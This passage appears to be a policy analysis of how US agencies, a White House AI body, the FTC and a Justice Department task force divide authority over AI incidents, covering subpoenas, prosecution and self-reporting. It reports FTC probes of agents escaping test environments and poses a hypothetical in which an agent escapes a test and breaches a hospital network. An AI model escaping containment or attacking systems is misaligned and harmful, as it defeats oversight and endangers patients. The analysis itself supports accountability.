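|---|---|---|---|
| Setting policy | Congress, and agencies within the laws it passes | The White House Force coordinates policy and advises Trump | Whether agencies have to follow its recommendations |
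| Gathering incident reports | No agency has a general power over AI incidents, but the FTC can demand information from a company | Emil Michael is building a system for the White House Force | What companies must report, how fast, and who may read it |
| Assessing risk | Each agency in its own field | The Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security under the June order; the President's science advisers for the White House Force | Whether prosecutors will see the results |
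| Investigating | The Justice Department for crimes and civil claims; the FTC for unfair or deceptive business practices | The Justice task force coordinates the department's work | Who goes first when both want the same company's records |
| Suing | The Justice Department; the FTC in some cases | The Justice task force coordinates civil cases, including challenges to state AI laws | Whether the White House Force can propose targets |
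| Prosecuting | The Justice Department alone | The Justice task force coordinates, and may supervise | Whether a US attorney needs its agreement before bringing charges |
| Advising on rules | Any agency can advise; Congress and the regulators decide | Both bodies | Whose advice prevails if they disagree |

The third column is less certain than the second because the Force's charter does not seem to be public and most of what outsiders know about the Justice task force comes from press releases and news reports.

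### Why the White House Force can't prosecute

The U.S. Code's *Conduct of litigation reserved to Department of Justice* (2022) allows only Justice Department officers to conduct, or gather evidence for, any case in which the United States, a federal agency or a federal officer is a party or has an interest. Under a companion provision, *Supervision of litigation*, the Attorney General supervises these cases and directs every US attorney.

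Congress created the Justice Department in 1870 partly because agencies were spending heavily on outside lawyers, who sometimes took contradictory positions in court. Having the department handle the government's lawsuits still prevents such contradictions. If Michael's office and Clayton's could each file suits about AI agents, the government might present a judge with two different theories of who is responsible for an agent.

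Clayton could sign an indictment as US attorney in Manhattan in 2025, but he cannot do so as Director of National Intelligence or as chair of the White House Force. The closest workaround is for Blanche to appoint one of the Force's lawyers as a special attorney, which federal law allows, but that lawyer would then answer to Blanche.

The rule on evidence probably matters more from day to day. The White House Force can ask a company what went wrong, because asking for an incident report isn't litigation, but it has no subpoena power, so the company can decline. If the Force's staff started interviewing engineers to build a case, they would be doing the Justice Department's job.

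Both provisions make an exception for anything "otherwise authorized by law". Congress has used this exception for several regulators. The FTC is the relevant one here because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the White House Force.

### What Ferguson can do through the FTC

The FTC was investigating AI companies before the White House Force existed. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September that the investigation had begun earlier in the year. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported that the investigation concerns AI agents that escaped their testing environments. The legal question is whether the companies committed unfair or deceptive acts under the FTC Act, according to *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic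 Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that relays reports by CBS and ABC.

*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported on 15 October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House Force held its first official meeting the same day, and that week its leaders warned AI companies about late reporting. Within about a fortnight, both companies had received a subpoena from Ferguson's agency and a warning from the Force's leaders, including Ferguson himself. The companies could ignore the warning and suffer some political damage, but if they ignore the subpoena, the FTC can ask a judge to enforce it.

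After an investigation, the FTC's commissioners can vote to bring a case. An act is unfair under the statute if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so an accident can qualify. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), an appeals court let the FTC treat a hotel chain's poor data security as unfair after hackers stole guests' card details. The position of a developer that left an escape route open in its test environment looks fairly similar, although the hacking was done by the developer's own product rather than by outsiders.

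The ban on deceiving customers might give the White House accord some legal force. The FTC has long sued companies that break their published privacy promises. If a signatory advertised that outside auditors check its models and no auditor had ever visited, Ferguson could argue that it had misled customers. A pledge made only to Trump probably wouldn't be enough, because the company must have misled customers.

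Bot Mutiny notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, but a company normally pays them only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order, and no such rule covers escaped agents. A first offence under the general ban usually leads to a 20-year order requiring better safeguards and outside audits. Violating that order can be expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating one from 2012.

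The Justice Department filed the Facebook case because the FTC must offer most civil penalty cases to the department and wait 45 days before suing on its own. If the commissioners think a company has committed a crime, the FTC Act requires them to send the facts to the Attorney General. Ferguson therefore has a route to the prosecutors that is much older than the main link and doesn't depend on the White House.

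The FTC can demand information from METR but probably can't sue it, because most of the FTC Act covers only for-profit organizations. The FTC's orders also have to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order that told a medical testing company to have reasonable security without saying what that meant. An order that only told a company to keep its agents under control would be open to the same objection.

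The other leaders have less direct power over companies:

- Michael can influence what the Pentagon buys. In March 2026 it formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and Anthropic sued.
- Clayton can direct intelligence agencies to study a threat. A 1981 executive order requires heads of those agencies to report certain possible crimes to the Attorney General, so some of what he learns may have to go to prosecutors whether he likes it or not.
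- Kupor's personnel office has almost no authority over private companies.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a member of the White House Force but not a leader of it, can freeze the American assets of foreign hackers. Each of these officials could use his own agency's powers after a discussion at the Force. A court would then decide whether the agency had acted lawfully, regardless of whether the Force had approved.

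### Policy by prosecution, enforcement by warning

The Justice task force does policy work in two ways. First, it advises on future regulation, and Weiss's call for stronger risk reporting is close to the job the White House Force gave Michael. Second, although the department has no power to write a reporting rule for the industry, it can set one for a single company by agreeing not to prosecute if the company reports every serious incident for three years. After several such settlements, other developers would start treating the terms as the standard.

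The Justice Department task force's suits over state AI laws are also policy. Board Stewardship's *US Justice Department Forms Task Force To Challenge State AI Laws* reports that the January group had to consult White House aides, including David Sacks, about such suits. Because the defendants are states and the dispute is about who should regulate, it is more ordinary for a President's adviser to help choose whom the government sues here than in a fraud case, where it would be alarming.

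The White House Force is a policy body, but it has moved towards enforcement, first with its October warning to companies. If regulators follow the November advice on limiting liability that Emergent reported, the Force will in effect have decided that some companies won't pay fines.

Some overlap between enforcement and policy is unavoidable. No department can enforce every law equally, so prosecutors make a policy choice when they pursue, for example, AI-enabled hacking before exaggerated AI advertising. The overlap becomes a problem when a company can't tell which official is making a request or what happens if it refuses.

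### An escaped agent in a hospital network

Suppose a lab in California is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased agent on a Friday evening. The agent is supposed to attack a mock network, but someone has left the test connected to the internet. The agent gets into the network of a hospital in Ohio, copies 4,000 patients' records and takes down the appointment system for six hours. An engineer notices odd traffic on Saturday morning, and by Monday the lab knows what happened.

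1. *Documented.* The government expects to hear from the lab. The leaders of the White House Force warned companies about late reports in October, according to Stan, but they have not published a deadline.
2. *Documented.* The hospital has to report as well. Federal health privacy rules give it at most 60 days to tell the patients and the health department about a breach of this size. The lab can't count on silence.
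3. *Inferred.* The lab reports on Tuesday, and the Force's leaders ask for an explanation. They took up the case of Anthropic's visa applications in October, and this is more serious.
4. *Inferred.* Somebody at the Force passes the report to Woodward and Weiss. The main link exists, but no official has said that incident reports travel along it. The hospital may well have called the FBI by then.
5. *Documented.* The FBI can investigate, and a federal grand jury can subpoena the lab's logs. Neither needs the White House Force's permission.
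6. *Inferred.* The Justice task force settles whether prosecutors in Ohio or California take the lead. This is the kind of coordination the department created it for, though nobody has published a procedure.
7. *Inferred.* The FTC sends its own demand for documents, as it did to OpenAI and Anthropic over earlier incidents.
8. *Documented.* Prosecutors have to look for a guilty state of mind. Under the December guidance, as Smalley reported, unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability.
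9. *Inferred.* The department declines to charge anyone for Friday night, and the lab ends up with an FTC order and a lawsuit from the hospital.

The last step could go differently if, as in the travel company example, somebody at the lab discovered the break-in on Saturday and let it continue, or falsified the logs afterwards. J News Network reported that Blanche promised in November to prosecute people who use AI to target "critical U.S. infrastructure", which would presumably include a hospital.

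The outcome then depends on what people at the lab knew on Saturday, and Tuesday's report to the White House Force might be the best evidence of that.

### Whether prosecutors could use a voluntary report

Prosecutors could probably use what the lab told the Pentagon as evidence against it. Under the ordinary rules of evidence, a party's own statements are admissible against it, and a corporation has no Fifth Amendment right to refuse to incriminate itself. If the lab wrote on Tuesday that "staff first noticed unusual traffic on Saturday at 9.40", a prosecutor could show that sentence to a jury. This would be true even if the lab had written to a Pentagon official to cooperate, unless a statute or a written promise barred prosecutors from using the statement.

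Existing statutes only partly protect companies that share information with the government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act stops regulators from using shared threat information to punish a company's lawful activities, but it lets the government use that information to prosecute hacking, identity theft and espionage. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 gives stronger protection to reports made in good faith to the Department of Homeland Security. Nobody may use these reports directly in a civil suit without the company's consent, though this act also makes an exception for criminal cases. It is not clear that a report to Michael at the Pentagon would qualify for this protection.

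Civil officials can usually pass evidence to prosecutors lawfully as well. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use answers a company had given in a civil case about mislabelled products. The justices suggested the result might differ if the government had brought the civil case only to get evidence for a prosecution. The lab's lawyers could make that argument if the Force had requested the report for the prosecutors, but they would need proof.

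A company might report anyway, because the department gives credit for self-reporting. But its leniency policies have long required a company to come forward before an investigation is imminent. Suppose the lab reports to Michael on Tuesday, his office tells Woodward on Wednesday, and the lab's lawyers call the department on Friday. The lab's own report to Michael may have made that call too late, so a careful lawyer would call both offices on the same day.

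Private suits pose a further risk. If the lab hands over its lawyers' analysis along with the facts, most courts would hold that it has given up the confidentiality of that analysis, and the hospital could then ask for it.

*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation came "amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed AI security incidents". That doesn't establish that disclosure caused the investigation, and companies that report incidents weeks late should expect regulators to take an interest. Still, a lab that sees its competitors disclose incidents and receive subpoenas may decide to report as little as possible.

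Aviation has a better system. Pilots send accounts of their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before anyone else sees them. NASA cannot punish pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which can, waives its penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The protection excludes accidents and crimes. Something like this could work for near misses in AI testing, where the government mostly wants to learn what went wrong. It would work less well for the hospital breach, because there are only a few leading labs and people could tell which one a report about a hospital in Ohio involved, even with the name removed.

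The White House Force can't grant immunity from prosecution, but the Justice Department could promise, for instance, that prosecutors won't use the text of a company's report against it if the report was prompt and honest. Prosecutors could still investigate and find the same facts in the logs. This seems reasonable, since the government would lose little evidence and hear about more incidents.

### The rules on White House contact with prosecutors

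If the Force's leaders can pass the hospital report to Woodward, they may also be tempted to tell him what to do with it. The department has had rules about such instructions since the years after Watergate, the scandal in which President Nixon's aides tried to use federal investigations against his enemies and obstruct the investigation into themselves.

Attorney General Merrick Garland issued a version of the department's policy on White House contacts in July 2021. It allowed the department to tell the White House about a particular investigation or case only if the President needed the information to do his job and sharing it was appropriate from a law enforcement perspective. Only the Attorney General or the Deputy could start a conversation about a criminal case, while the Associate Attorney General could start one about civil enforcement. At the White House, contact went through the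 President, the Vice President or the White House Counsel's senior lawyers. After the first contact, officials on both sides could authorise others to continue.

The main link doesn't fit these rules well. As Associate Attorney General, Woodward could discuss a civil suit against the lab with the White House Counsel, but he couldn't start a conversation about prosecuting it. Weiss couldn't start either conversation without authorisation, and Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor aren't on the White House side of the list. General discussion of policy was always allowed, so those four could still ask how prosecutors treat escaped agents.

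National security work had an exception, because investigators and White House security staff need to talk quickly about a terrorist or a spy. The exception did not cover cases already in court. Clayton might argue that an out-of-control AI agent in a hospital is a national security matter, and he might be right if no charges have been filed. But an exception that broad would cover a large share of the Justice task force's serious cases.

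It is unclear how much of Garland's memorandum is still in effect. Neither Bondi nor Blanche seems to have announced a replacement, and either could have revoked it without telling anyone outside the department. The memorandum is a policy rather than a statute, and no company could ask a court to enforce it.

In practice, Trump has openly told the department whom to investigate. In September 2025 he urged Bondi on Truth Social to act against several opponents, including the former FBI director James Comey, whom prosecutors indicted five days later. A judge dismissed the case that November because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. On 8 November 2026, three days after the department announced its task force, *Blanche backs Trump call for DOJ inquiry into Democratic impeachment push* (Parks, 2026) reported Blanche's support for another such request. Rules that limit which aides may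 telephone which officials have little effect when the President states his wishes publicly and the Attorney General agrees.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the President may direct a prosecution. Saikrishna Prakash argued in *The Chief Prosecutor* (2005) that he may, because the Constitution gives him the executive power and prosecution is part of it. Bruce Green and Rebecca Roiphe disputed this view in *Can the President Control the Department of Justice?* (2018), arguing that Congress gave authority over cases to the Attorney General and that long practice supports reading those laws as protecting prosecutors' independent judgement. A President who dislikes a decision can dismiss the Attorney General, but doing so hurts him politically.

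The Supreme Court moved towards Prakash's position in *Trump v. United States* (2024). The majority treated investigation and prosecution as core executive functions and wrote that the President may discuss particular cases with Justice Department officials. The case was about a former President's immunity, so it didn't decide whether an Attorney General must obey an order to charge someone. But the ruling makes a legal challenge to the main link very unlikely to succeed.

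### The dispute over a single channel

The practical argument for one channel is that a prosecutor in Ohio who gets a call from Michael's office about the hospital case can refuse to discuss it and pass on Woodward's number. Two named officials then know what the White House has asked for. If something improper happens, Congress knows whom to summon, and Democrats, who take control of it in January, will have strong reason to do so.

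People who share Prakash's view can add that voters elect the President but not the US attorney in Ohio, and that contact with the White House therefore makes prosecutors more accountable.

This argument is weaker than it could be because Dille calls the task force only the "main" link, so an aide who gets an unwelcome answer from Woodward can still try somebody else. The department also has not announced that Woodward and Weiss must keep a record of requests about particular cases. Without a record, an official who testifies to Congress a year later can say they do not remember the requests.

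Critics of the arrangement could point to the last time the department took up the concerns of a Director of National Intelligence, when an intelligence chief with the President's confidence in effect set the subject of an investigation. The department's *Justice Department Announces Formation of Strike Force to Assess Evidence* said the department would examine material that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, had made public, and consider legal steps. Bondi called Gabbard a friend and thanked her for "her partnership". Blanche also used the word "partnership" about Clayton.

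Other evidence concerns the department as a whole. Talking Points Memo's *DOJ Taps Gang, Terrorism Prosecutors to Crack Down on Political Groups* reported that two prosecutors had the job of carrying out a White House directive. Raw Story's *Trump's 'well-rehearsed' war on DOJ has 'nothing to stop' it* (2026) reports ProPublica editor Jesse Eisinger's argument that Trump is succeeding in taking over the department and that nothing now stands in his way. The second claim is too strong, because judges have thrown out cases, including Comey's.

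The administration's defenders can fairly reply that none of these examples involves an AI company, and that passing on information is not the same as ordering a prosecution. A US attorney would still have to persuade a grand jury that a lab probably committed a crime, and then prove it to a trial jury beyond reasonable doubt. Trump would also hardly need Woodward and Weiss to help him punish a lab, since he can call Blanche directly.

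That reply is more convincing for charges than for favours, because courts examine the cases prosecutors bring and almost never the ones they decline. Once prosecutors have filed charges, a judge has to approve dropping them, which gives the public at least some view of the reasons. In February 2025 the department ordered prosecutors in Manhattan to drop a corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. The acting US attorney resigned in protest. The judge thought the request looked like a bargain over immigration policy, and he dismissed the case permanently so that the department couldn't use the threat of reviving it to pressure Adams.

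AI companies have many reasons to want favours and many ways to seek them. Their chiefs have lunch with Trump, some give money to his campaigns, and the leaders of the White House Force need their cooperation to make the accord work. The department's filings for xAI and the FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic could easily have separate, innocent explanations, and there is no public evidence that the White House arranged either. But a company that was subpoenaed while the government backed its rival would find those explanations hard to believe. If the White House called prosecutors and persuaded them not to charge the lab, the hospital in Ohio would probably learn only that the investigation had closed.
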